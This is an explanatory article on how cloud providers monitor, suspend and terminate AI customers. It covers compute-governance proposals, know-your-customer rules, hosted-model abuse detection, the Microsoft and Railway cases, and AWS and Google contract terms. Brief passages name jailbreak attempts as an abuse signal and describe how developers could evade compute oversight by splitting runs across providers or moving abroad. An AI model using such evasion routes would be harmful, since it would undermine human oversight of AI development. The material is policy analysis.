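# How cloud providers can suspend or cut off AI customers, and the legal limits on doing so

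## What cloud providers control and whose rules they enforce

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, storage or hosted software from its data centres. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave specialise in renting out the chips that AI work needs. Few organisations can afford to fill a data centre with these chips, so most of those that train, run or call AI models do so as customers of a provider. These AI customers depend on their providers, which can stop their work remotely and without going to court first.

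"Cut-off" is the general word for suspension, termination and access revocation. In a suspension, the provider temporarily blocks some or all of the customer's services while the contract stays in force. Termination ends the contract. Access revocation withdraws the credentials or permissions for a particular service, model or resource.

Halden, an invented company, trains a language model on chips rented from the cloud and then sells it through a hosted model service, which lets a cloud provider's customers call a ready-made model. One buyer is a law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts. Halden is a customer of the cloud while it trains the model and a supplier to the cloud once it sells it, and different rules apply to each role.

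### What a provider can see and switch off

Halden can get computing power in several ways. It could buy its own chips and rent only floor space, electricity and cooling in someone else's data centre. It could lease a whole cluster, a large group of linked machines that the provider sets aside for Halden alone. It could use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), renting machines from a shared pool for as long as it needs them and running its own software on them. Or it could give its code and data to a managed training platform, which finds the machines, starts the job and restarts it after a fault. The law firm only has to send text to the hosted model service, where the provider runs Halden's model on its own machines and returns an answer.

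| Layer of service | What the provider can see | What the provider can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Space in a data centre | Electricity use, visitors to the building, traffic volume on any lines it supplies | Power, network links and physical entry |
| Whole leased cluster | The above, plus the health and activity of any machines it manages | Single machines or the entire cluster |
| IaaS | Account and payment details, machines rented, hours used, power and network activity | Machines, storage, network access or the account |
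| Managed training platform | The above, plus the settings and progress of each job | One training job, or the account |
| Hosted model service | Which account calls which model and how often; prompts and answers pass through its systems, though its contract may bar it from keeping or reading them | One customer's access to one model, a model for all customers, or the account |

A data-centre landlord knows little about Halden's work and has only blunt ways to stop it. The operator of a hosted model service knows far more and can restrict one customer's use of one model.

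IaaS lies between those two, and most of the uncertainty about what providers know concerns it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used published privacy policies and conversations with the companies, including six interviews, to work out what IaaS providers already collect. Billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how long. Providers also monitor power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their systems working properly, and some record how hard each chip is working. They do not routinely inspect a customer's code or training data, and do so only with permission, to maintain the cluster, or when the law compels them.

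A provider can estimate the size of a workload, meaning a computing task that a customer runs, without looking inside it. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose Halden rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the chips reach 40% of that peak. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is an upper limit on any one training run, since Halden may have divided the time among several smaller jobs.

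According to Heim and colleagues, large training runs tend to keep chips steadily busy, produce regular traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. A provider could probably tell from this pattern that Halden is training a large model, but it could not tell whether the training data consists of novels or papers on toxic chemistry.

This limited knowledge also restricts how precisely an IaaS provider can act. Heim and colleagues rated revoking an account's access as highly feasible and already widely used, but judged that providers could not yet act against a particular model without observing the customer's code or data. If Halden ran one objectionable model among twenty harmless projects, its provider might have to stop machines without knowing which project each one served. "Confidential computing" is a possible remedy. The hardware shields data from the machine's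 owner but lets the customer prove selected facts about it. Halden could then keep its data private while showing that it had not used a certain dataset. When the paper appeared, nobody had fully validated these techniques for such checks in commercial operation.

### Three sources of rules

The most common source of rules is the provider's own acceptable use policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do with its services. The provider writes the policy, interprets it and decides whether Halden has broken it. If the provider gets the facts wrong, Halden has a contract dispute with it, and Halden's first appeal will normally go to the provider itself. A provider can use this power without waiting for legislation. Heim and colleagues point out that it could add AI safety conditions to its terms of service and enforce them itself.

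The law firm must also follow the model maker's usage terms. These pass-through terms bind customers who reach a model through a cloud provider. Suppose Halden forbids using its model to give the public legal advice that a lawyer has not reviewed. Halden knows best what its rule means, but the provider controls the law firm's access and may hold the only usage records. The agreement between Halden and the provider determines who decides whether the firm broke the rule, and the firm has probably never seen that agreement. If the firm appeals, the provider may refer it to Halden, and Halden may reply that it has no access to the account.

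The third source is law, including direct government orders. When an authority orders a provider to cut off Halden by name, the authority has made the decision. The provider risks a penalty if it disobeys, and its complaints desk cannot reverse the order, so Halden has to challenge it with the authority or in court. Most law is less specific, typically forbidding service to a class of customers. The provider then has to determine who belongs to that class, and it carries much of the risk of a mistake.

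A US export rule of January 2025 warned infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers about helping companies from most foreign countries train certain advanced AI models. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, a provider might have aided and abetted a violation if the finished model was then exported without the licence required for its destination. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the method is common in export control.

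One incident can fall under all three sources. If a thief uses the law firm's stolen password to make Halden's model write malicious software, the conduct probably breaks the provider's policy, Halden's terms and the criminal law. The provider may be able to choose which rule to cite when it blocks the account. That choice determines whom the law firm must persuade and what it must show. Depending on the rule cited, the firm must show that it did nothing wrong under the provider's policy, that Halden reads its own terms differently, or that an authority has no objection to the firm's return.

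### A proposal to make providers intermediaries

Governments that regulate AI developers have relied heavily on what the developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, to check those reports. Airlines already do something similar when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they monitor for money laundering. Heim and colleagues limit the proposal to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which take so much computing power that few customers would be covered. They describe it as a conceptual model, not a comprehensive blueprint ready for use. Its definition of compute provision includes IaaS and some managed platforms but excludes hosted model services, so it would apply more readily to Halden's training than to the law firm's use of the finished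 model.

The proposal gives providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft with guards, access controls and network defences. According to the proposal, good existing practice would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, a provider keeps records of who used its machines and how much. It already collects much of this information for billing, and investigators could use it after an accident to trace who built a system. As a verifier, a provider checks the customer's identity, the type of workload and the amount of computing against what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it restricts computing power for customers or workloads that break the rules.

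Identity checks are the most developed part of the verifier's role. They come from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who a client is before it provides certain services. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require the same of compute providers. They reasoned that a seller cannot retrieve an exported chip or control its use, whereas a provider that rents out chips can shut off access at any time and knows how much computing each customer uses. But a provider can refuse a banned company only if it recognises that company, so it needs to check who its customers are.

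Egan and Heim recommended these checks only for customers whose use passed a threshold, measured in total computing operations, which government and industry would revise as training became more efficient. They also called for clear duties to keep records and report high-risk customers, a capable unit inside the US Commerce Department, and agreement with other countries so that customers could not avoid the checks by moving abroad.

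Determined customers could still get around such a scheme. They can falsify much of the information that providers collect, so Heim and colleagues look to the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, including investigations into who really owns a company. Customers can also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Even accurate identity checks would not be enough on their own, because Halden may be the company it claims to be and still train a model that the rules forbid.

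### Why verification and enforcement are separate

Heim and colleagues consider it crucial to keep verification and enforcement distinct, although they think the two work best together. Verification can detect a customer's breach, and enforcement can include cutting that customer off.

Their first reason is that a provider may act on information from outside. Halden's usage might look normal while a law enforcement agency holds intelligence that a criminal group controls the company. The provider could then suspend the account even though its own checks had found nothing. Halden would find it hard to contest the suspension because the agency would hold the evidence against it, and the provider might not be free to share that evidence.

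The second reason is that a breach need not lead to a cut-off. If Halden's training run turned out to be larger than declared, the provider could ask for an explanation, refer the matter to a regulator, stop that one workload or reduce the number of machines. The paper also mentions fines, though a private company could presumably impose one only if its contract allowed it.

Errors in automated detection make milder responses more attractive. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished between AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. They warn that an error rate of even 5% may be too high in practice. For example, suppose a provider screens 10,000 workloads, of which 10 break a rule, and its software correctly classifies 95% of both the workloads that break the rule and those that comply.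 It will catch nine or ten of the real breaches and wrongly flag about 500 compliant workloads, so only about one flag in fifty will be right. Those flags could justify a closer look, but if the provider cut off every flagged customer, most of those it cut off would have broken no rule.

### What had become law by late 2026

US policy was moving towards parts of this scheme when the paper was written. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US IaaS providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, lists it as not enacted.

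Customer checks instead became binding through export controls, for a narrower group of companies. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access a condition of licences to export certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the wider rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November 2026. It restricts chip supplies to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. To comply, data centres must, among other things, carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them.

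Congress also received proposals that come closer to making cloud providers enforcers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) reported in July on a House bill that would require AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. That duty would fall on Halden, not on the company that rents it chips. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, does apply to cloud providers. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

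## The measures available, from a warning to closing the account

An enforcement measure is a step a provider takes against a customer over a breach of rules. How severely it affects an AI customer depends on what happens to the customer's running jobs, stored weights and credentials. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that staff and software use to prove their identity. Many AI customers also have users of their own, who can lose service without having broken any rule.

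| Measure | Running jobs and the customer's own users | Stored weights and credentials | Speed | How far the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for information | No effect | No effect, though the customer may have to replace stolen keys | Immediate, with time to respond | Fully |
| Report to an authority | No direct effect | No effect | Immediate | It can correct a report but not recall it |
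| Refusal of new capacity | Current jobs continue, larger ones cannot start | No effect | At the next request | Fully, if the chips are still free |
| Lower quota or slower service | Users wait or get errors; a large training job may have to restart | No effect | Seconds to minutes | Fully, apart from lost time |
| Stopping one workload | The job ends and its users lose service | Saved weights remain and credentials still work | Seconds to minutes | The job resumes from its last save |
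| Revoking access to one model or service | Requests to it fail, other work continues | Files remain; the permissions for that service lapse | Seconds to minutes | Fully, apart from lost time |
| Suspending the account | Jobs stop or become unreachable, and users lose service | Weights remain but out of reach; credentials stop working | Minutes | Access can return in minutes, services may take hours |
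| Termination and deletion | All service ends | Credentials lapse, and the provider eventually deletes the weights | Usually weeks or months until deletion | Not at all after deletion, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

### Measures that leave existing work running

A warning usually arrives by email. Google Cloud sends abuse notices about leaked keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing pages, and requires the customer to fix the problem promptly. The customer is often a victim too. For example, a thief who finds Halden's key in a public code repository can rent machines at Halden's expense, and Halden may first learn of the theft from the notice. Halden can then cancel the key and delete the thief's machines while its own jobs keep running.

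According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may ask customers of Bedrock, its hosted model service, to explain how they use it. AWS sends the request to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. If that address belongs to someone who left a year ago, Halden could miss a routine request and be suspended.

Google may suspend a project without notice if a breach creates an emergency security issue. Immediate suspension is understandable when a hijacked account is being used to attack others, but it can also make the problem harder to fix. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Project Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a customer complained that the suspension prevented them from replacing their keys and deleting unauthorised resources. The post gives only the customer's side, but the complaint is plausible because a suspension blocks the controls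 needed to make those repairs.

A provider can also report a customer to an authority and leave the service running. If Amazon Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block that request, and AWS may report the matter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that collects such reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors on how much computing each customer has used. A three-month training run could be over before anyone read the report, so these reports would be more useful for investigating a run than for stopping it.

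Refusing new capacity restricts a customer before there is any work to lose. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could withhold the computing power for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse computing power above a regulatory threshold to anyone whose identity they have not verified. Hosted model services already apply a milder restriction. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), customers of Google's Vertex AI must complete explicit consent steps before they can use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

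A provider can instead lower a customer's quota, which is the most machines an account may run or the most requests it may send in a given time. Heim and colleagues compare slower access with the temporary hold a bank places on a transaction that needs review. With a lower quota, the law firm's summaries arrive late, or some requests fail and its software has to retry them.

Losing machines disrupts a training run more. Its chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so losing a tenth of its machines is likely to halt the run instead of slowing it by a tenth. Halden would then have to restart it on fewer machines.

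### Stopping one workload

Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a file with the current weights and whatever else it needs to resume. If the provider stops the job without warning, Halden loses all the training done since the last checkpoint. The stop can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average Halden loses half an interval of training.

Suppose Halden now rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, so the run costs $30,000 an hour, and saves a checkpoint every hour. An abrupt stop destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $15,000. If the chips then sit idle for eight hours while Halden and the provider settle the matter, and Halden still has to pay for them, that costs another $240,000.

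Measurements from real training runs fit the half-interval rule. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal stops during training on 504 chips and found an average loss of 0.98 hours. In one phase, the checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart. According to *Checkmate* (2025), Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 chips with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so each failure wasted 4,096 chip-hours on average, or about $12,000 at Halden's price. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period of the training. Developers of large models therefore expect sudden stops and know how to recover from them, and one more stop does little damage if the machines come back quickly.

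In an orderly stop, the provider lets the software save a checkpoint before the machines shut down. If that takes five minutes, it uses $2,500 of chip time and saves Halden about $12,500 on average, roughly 5% of the $255,000 total. Advance notice can save far more, because Halden may avoid the whole cost if it can answer the provider's questions while the job is still running. Otherwise, Halden can at least try to end the rental or find other work for the chips.

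These sums leave out staff time and any delay to the model's release. They also do not apply to a workload that answers users' requests, which has little unsaved progress to lose. The damage there comes from users who get no answers and may switch to a competitor.

An IaaS provider may not know which machines a given workload runs on, so it might need the customer's help to stop that workload, or have to stop more than it intended.

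### Revoking access to one model or service

Hosted model services allow finer control. *Beyond Training* explains that they can grant access to a whole organisation, one project or a single API key, the secret code a piece of software uses to identify itself. A provider could block the law firm's litigation team's key without affecting the other teams. The service checks permissions when a request arrives, so the team's next request would fail. Halden's weights would not be affected, because the law firm never had them. If the firm had paid for a version of the model adapted to its own documents, that version could remain in storage, but the firm could not use it.

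Such a block is easy for the provider to impose and technically easy to lift, but the customer cannot lift it. In *Azure AI Foundry* (May 2026), Le described running a small batch of requests on Microsoft's cloud, receiving a message about suspicious activity and then being unable to set up any model for days. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource, that changing the settings would not help and that the customer would have to appeal.

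#### How hosted model services detect abuse

Microsoft publishes its procedure for detecting misuse of a group of hosted models that includes OpenAI's. Software first classifies prompts and answers by the type and severity of any harmful content. It then checks for patterns in the customer's use and gives higher scores to misuse that is frequent, severe or apparently deliberate, such as repeated attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

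Microsoft may send a sample of the flagged material for review, normally by another AI model. An employee may look at it if the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers responsible for severe or repeated abuse may not get that chance.

This arrangement is awkward for a law firm with confidential client documents. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, although automated review may continue. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the software then suspects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the firm to accept human review to reduce the risk of slower service or suspension.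 The firm may therefore have to let a person see confidential documents to get a false alarm checked.

Amazon Bedrock monitors the use of some of the strongest models more intrusively. In one version of its documentation, AWS says that its abuse detection is fully automated, that no human has access to prompts or answers, and that Bedrock does not store them. AWS lists exceptions in the version for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the software flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for automated checks. Some customers are exempt from retention for now.

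AWS does not share the retained prompts and answers with the model makers. If AWS cut off a customer for breaking a model maker's rules, the model maker could not use this material to check whether AWS was right.

#### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of a government customer's services without looking at the customer's data. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which does intelligence work. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review on 15 August.

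Microsoft can disable one Azure subscription and leave a customer's others running, because each subscription groups services together for billing and access. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The decision covered particular cloud storage and AI services, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

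According to Smith, the reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show how much data a customer stores, but usually not the contents. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Without those sources, Microsoft might never have looked into the matter.

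Microsoft's action was precise, but it came seven weeks after the article. The unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to extracts from The Guardian republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. If the unit did move the data, Microsoft stopped it from using those services again but did not deprive it of the recordings.

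Some critics also thought the measure was too narrow. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

### Suspending the account

The scope of a suspension depends on what the provider suspends. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* distinguish between a project (one set of machines and data), a user's account, and the billing account that pays for one or more projects. When Google suspends a project, the project's workloads shut down and its users lose access. When Google suspends a billing account, every resource attached to it is suspended.

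Google also suspends a project if it suspends the user account of the project's only owner. If one engineer at Halden were the sole owner of its training project, a dispute between Google and that engineer could halt the training. Google recommends having more than one owner.

AWS handles suspended accounts somewhat differently. In *Do AWS still charge if your account is suspended?*, an exchange on AWS's question-and-answer site, David C explained that customers cannot reach their data or running machines and that all their software's calls to AWS fail. AWS does not immediately delete the data or permanently shut down the machines, and it continues to charge for them. Halden could therefore pay $30,000 an hour for chips it could not use.

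#### The mistaken suspension of Railway

In May 2026, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, in an automated action that also affected many other customers. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives the times below, in UTC, which show how long recovery from a suspension can take.

| Time | Event |
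|---|---|
| 19 May, 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises the alarm |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google Cloud has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Railway regains access to the account, but its machines are off and its disks out of reach |
| 22:35 | Railway's workloads on AWS and on its own machines start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 20 May, about 01:30 | Machines and network begin to recover |
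| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and logins work again |
| 06:14 | The outage ends, and Railway continues to monitor its systems |

The times are approximate, since Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, after staff had found the cause of the outage. Railway regained its account within about twenty minutes of the first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, machines and networking each had to recover separately. Railway then held back new software releases to keep the backlog from overwhelming its systems. The code-hosting service GitHub also began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once. This temporarily blocked some logins.

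Railway had spread its work across Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines, but the system that directed network traffic to each customer's software ran on Google Cloud. Railway's other sites had temporary copies of those directions, and when the copies expired, traffic could no longer reach software that was still running. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this design and report that Railway is changing it. An AI customer could make the same mistake by keeping spare copies of its model with a second provider while its login system depended entirely on the first.

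Railway's 3 million users could not reach their database backups during the outage, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. At least one customer hurriedly moved to Azure. InfoQ also noted that Google had not publicly explained why it suspended the account, so most of what is publicly known comes from Railway.

Eight hours is probably close to a good result, because Railway had broken no rule, it reached its Google account manager within minutes, and Google restored access almost at once. If a provider believed a customer had broken the rules, the customer might wait days for a decision before technical recovery could begin. Each day of waiting would cost Halden $720,000 for its 10,000 chips.

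### Terminating the contract and deleting the data

Deletion normally comes long after the cut-off. Google Cloud marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it fully about 30 days later. Some resources are deleted much sooner, including those in Cloud Storage, Google's general file store. That is a natural place to keep weights and checkpoints, so Halden cannot count on the full 30 days.

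AWS has a shorter timetable for customers who do not pay. Kraig E. confirmed on AWS's question-and-answer site that AWS closes an account 30 days after suspending it and terminates it 90 days after that. Customers who close their own accounts can reopen them within 90 days, according to the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account*, and services that were running before the closure will then resume. A provider that ends a contract over a breach of its AI rules might apply a different timetable.

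Losing the weights would be far worse for Halden than losing half an hour of training. If the provider deleted the only copy, Halden would have to pay for the training again, which would cost $43.2 million if it took 60 days on its 10,000 chips.

A second copy with another provider removes most of that risk and is easy to make. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about eleven minutes. Halden would have to make the copy in advance, because a suspended customer can no longer reach its files.

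### What the measures cannot reach

Because weights are easy to copy, a warning that gives Halden time to save its work also gives a customer who is breaking the rules time to take a dangerous model elsewhere. Providers therefore have some reason to act without notice when they fear serious harm, even though most honest customers would be better off with a warning. If a customer already has a copy with another provider, even a sudden suspension will only delay that customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes cloud access controls as ready for use today, but identifies customers' ability to move to providers in less regulated countries as their main weakness.

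A provider can switch off a machine regardless of what is running on it, but if the customer's data is encrypted, the provider may never learn that it has a reason to. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring the content of highly confidential workloads, or of any work on rented hardware, might require advances in confidential computing. Providers could instead look for unusual amounts of computing, for instance from a customer who uses AI to search large amounts of code for security flaws, but it is uncertain whether such misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

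If a customer splits its work among several providers, being cut off by one doesn't stop the work running on the others, and each provider may see too little computing use to trigger a check. Heim and colleagues think splitting the work this way would be hard for the largest models. They argue that each new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If governments set the threshold slightly above what current models need, a developer would have to spread the next model over more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere. Few providers are large enough, and dividing the work would slow it down.

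This argument is weaker for a customer who would accept a model only slightly above the threshold, since two providers might be enough. The customer could also train in stages, with one provider after another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record both the total computing power a customer uses and how fast the customer uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need a shared platform to compare their records. The platform would have to protect trade secrets, and competition law might limit what rival providers could tell each other.

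None of these measures work against a company that owns both its chips and its data centres. Many of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have little incentive to enforce rules against themselves. They suggest direct inspections by regulators and protection for whistleblowers. A company that keeps its own chips in someone else's building is easier to stop, because the landlord can cut the power. Governments might one day require chips that can be shut down remotely, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical.

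## Suspension and termination clauses in standard cloud contracts

A provider with the technical means to cut off a customer also needs a legal right to do so. For most customers, that right comes from a standard contract they accept by clicking a button. Under the AWS customer agreement (2026), customers can also accept by starting to use a service. Very large customers often negotiate their own terms, but suppose that Halden and the law firm have both accepted the published ones.

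The table compares the AWS agreement with Google's Cloud Terms of Service (2026). Both versions date from 1 June 2026, and the table includes one change Google made in September.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, harm to AWS's systems or other customers, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Breach of the acceptable use policy, danger to Google's services or customers, suspected break-in, legal necessity, breach of usage restrictions or of a service's own terms, late payment |
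| Standard of judgment | AWS must "reasonably determine" that a ground exists | Reasonable belief for some grounds, suspicion for a break-in, an actual breach for others |
| Notice of suspension | Suspension can begin as soon as AWS sends notice | A request to correct a policy breach; no advance notice on most other grounds |
| Cure period before suspension | None | 24 hours for a policy breach, with wide exceptions |
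| Cure period before termination for breach | 30 days, unless the problem has no remedy | 30 days; since September 2026, none if Google reasonably finds that the breach has no cure |
| Termination without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Scope of suspension | Any or all services, for the customer or one of its users | All or part of the customer's use |
| Charges during suspension | The customer owes whatever AWS bills, and AWS may choose not to bill | No specific rule; fees remain payable |
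| Data after termination | 30 days to retrieve it, but not after a termination for cause | Access ends with the contract, unless the terms or an order form provide otherwise |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services involved | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the whole product group, such as Google Cloud Platform |

### The AWS suspension clause, phrase by phrase

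AWS "may suspend" a customer but is not required to. Another clause keeps that choice open even if AWS has overlooked a breach in the past, so Halden could not defend itself simply by showing that AWS had tolerated the same conduct for months.

AWS can suspend "any portion or all" of the services, either for Halden or for one of Halden's users. The clause does not require AWS to choose the mildest measure that would solve the problem, such as blocking a single abusive user instead of the entire account.

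AWS can suspend a customer's access "immediately upon notice". An email counts as notice from the moment AWS sends it, whether or not anyone receives it, and AWS may also give notice by posting on its website. AWS can therefore suspend access as it sends the email, which leaves a customer that is training a model no time to save a checkpoint.

To suspend a customer, AWS must "reasonably determine" that one of the listed grounds exists. AWS makes that decision itself, and it needs sensible reasons but does not have to be right. If Halden tested its model's defences with a burst of simulated attacks and AWS mistook the traffic for a real attack, the contract would probably allow the suspension. To challenge it, Halden would have to show that AWS's conclusion was unreasonable on the information AWS had, and AWS holds most of that information.

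One ground for suspension is that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", which includes third parties with no connection to AWS. Another is that the use "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". This is the broadest ground because liability only has to be possible, even if nobody has sued or suffered harm and Halden has not broken the contract. If a publisher threatened to sue AWS over the books in Halden's training data, AWS might be able to suspend Halden before any court had looked at the claim.

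AWS can also suspend for a "material breach", roughly one serious enough to matter to the contract as a whole, so an out-of-date telephone number would not qualify. Halden is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what a thief does with a stolen password, unless AWS's breach caused the problem.

### From suspension to termination

Once AWS has suspended Halden, it may terminate the contract if the problem remains after 30 days, or immediately if the problem can't be fixed. The 30 days are a cure period, the time a contract gives a party to fix a breach, and Halden would have no service during it. AWS can instead send notice of a material breach and keep the service running for the 30 days. This would be far better for Halden, but AWS decides which option to use.

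At Halden's prices, 30 days of idle chips would cost $21.6 million if AWS billed for them all. The agreement lets AWS waive charges after a suspension "unless your account is reinstated". Read literally, this means AWS may bill a customer it reinstates after finding it innocent, yet may waive the same charges for a customer it terminates.

AWS can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", or because its relationship with a technology partner has ended. The customer does not get the usual 30 days to retrieve its data in any of these cases, even if it has done nothing wrong. AWS normally gives customers with unpaid accounts more time, but this agreement does not entitle a customer facing immediate termination to that timetable.

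AWS can terminate a customer's account without a reason if it gives 30 days' notice, and so can Google for its cloud platform. Even if Halden won a dispute over whether it broke a rule, the provider could restore its account and give notice the next day. Halden would still have 30 days to move its work, and at AWS it would have another 30 days after termination to collect its files if it had paid its bills.

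#### How the AWS wording has changed since 2017

Customers had less protection under the 2017 version of the agreement, which is public because a company filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. AWS could suspend a customer if it "determine[d]" that a ground for suspension existed, without the word "reasonably". Any breach, however small, was a ground for suspension, and every ground for suspension was also a ground for immediate termination. AWS could therefore have ended Halden's contract on the day it discovered a minor breach.

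The current version of the AWS agreement adds the word "reasonably", requires a breach to be material and normally gives a suspended customer 30 days before termination. AWS now has to take more care in reaching a decision, but the broad grounds concerning security, harm to other customers, liability and fraud are the same in substance. AWS could also withdraw these improvements quickly, because most changes to the agreement take effect as soon as it posts them.

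### Google's 24-hour rule and its exceptions

Under Google's terms, if Google learns that a customer or one of its users is breaking the acceptable use policy, it asks the customer to correct the violation. It may suspend the customer if the violation continues after 24 hours.

The next clause takes away much of this protection. It applies "notwithstanding" the 24-hour rule and allows immediate suspension of a customer who breaches any of a list of restrictions, including a ban on using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. On a literal reading, Google can skip the 24 hours whenever Halden itself breaks the policy. Halden could object that this reading makes the 24-hour rule almost pointless, and courts generally try to give every clause some effect. Google could answer that the rule still protects a customer whose users break the policy without its permission.

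Google can also suspend a customer immediately for breaching the Service Specific Terms, its additional rules for particular products. These include the rules for AI services, so a breach involving AI may well fall outside the 24-hour rule.

Google's wording is better for customers than AWS's in one respect. AWS can suspend a customer on any of its grounds if it reasonably believes that the ground applies. Google can also act on a reasonable belief to protect its services or comply with the law, but some of its other grounds require that the customer "is in breach". If Google suspended Halden on one of those grounds for a breach that had not happened, Halden could argue that the suspension was wrongful even if Google's belief had been reasonable.

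Google also promises to lift an immediate suspension once its cause is resolved, and to explain its reasons on request unless the law forbids it. The AWS suspension clause contains neither promise. A Google customer who disputes a violation may still run out of time, because the customer has 24 hours to correct it and staff answer most appeals within two business days, according to a Google support page.

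Google has since made termination easier. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, a revision of 2 September lets Google terminate without a cure period if it "reasonably determines" that a customer's material breach cannot be cured. Customers did not receive the same right against Google. AWS has a similar power, but neither contract defines which breaches cannot be cured. Halden could cure a breach by filing a late report or deleting a forbidden dataset, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

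Material changes to Google's cloud terms normally take effect 30 days after Google posts them, and customers accept the changes by continuing to use the service. The main alternative for a customer who objects is to move to another provider, which is difficult to do in 30 days while training a large model.

### Liability caps

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose Halden trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips rented from AWS and pays every bill, for a total of $43.2 million. If AWS then wrongly suspends Halden for five days, Halden could recover at most the $43.2 million it has paid.

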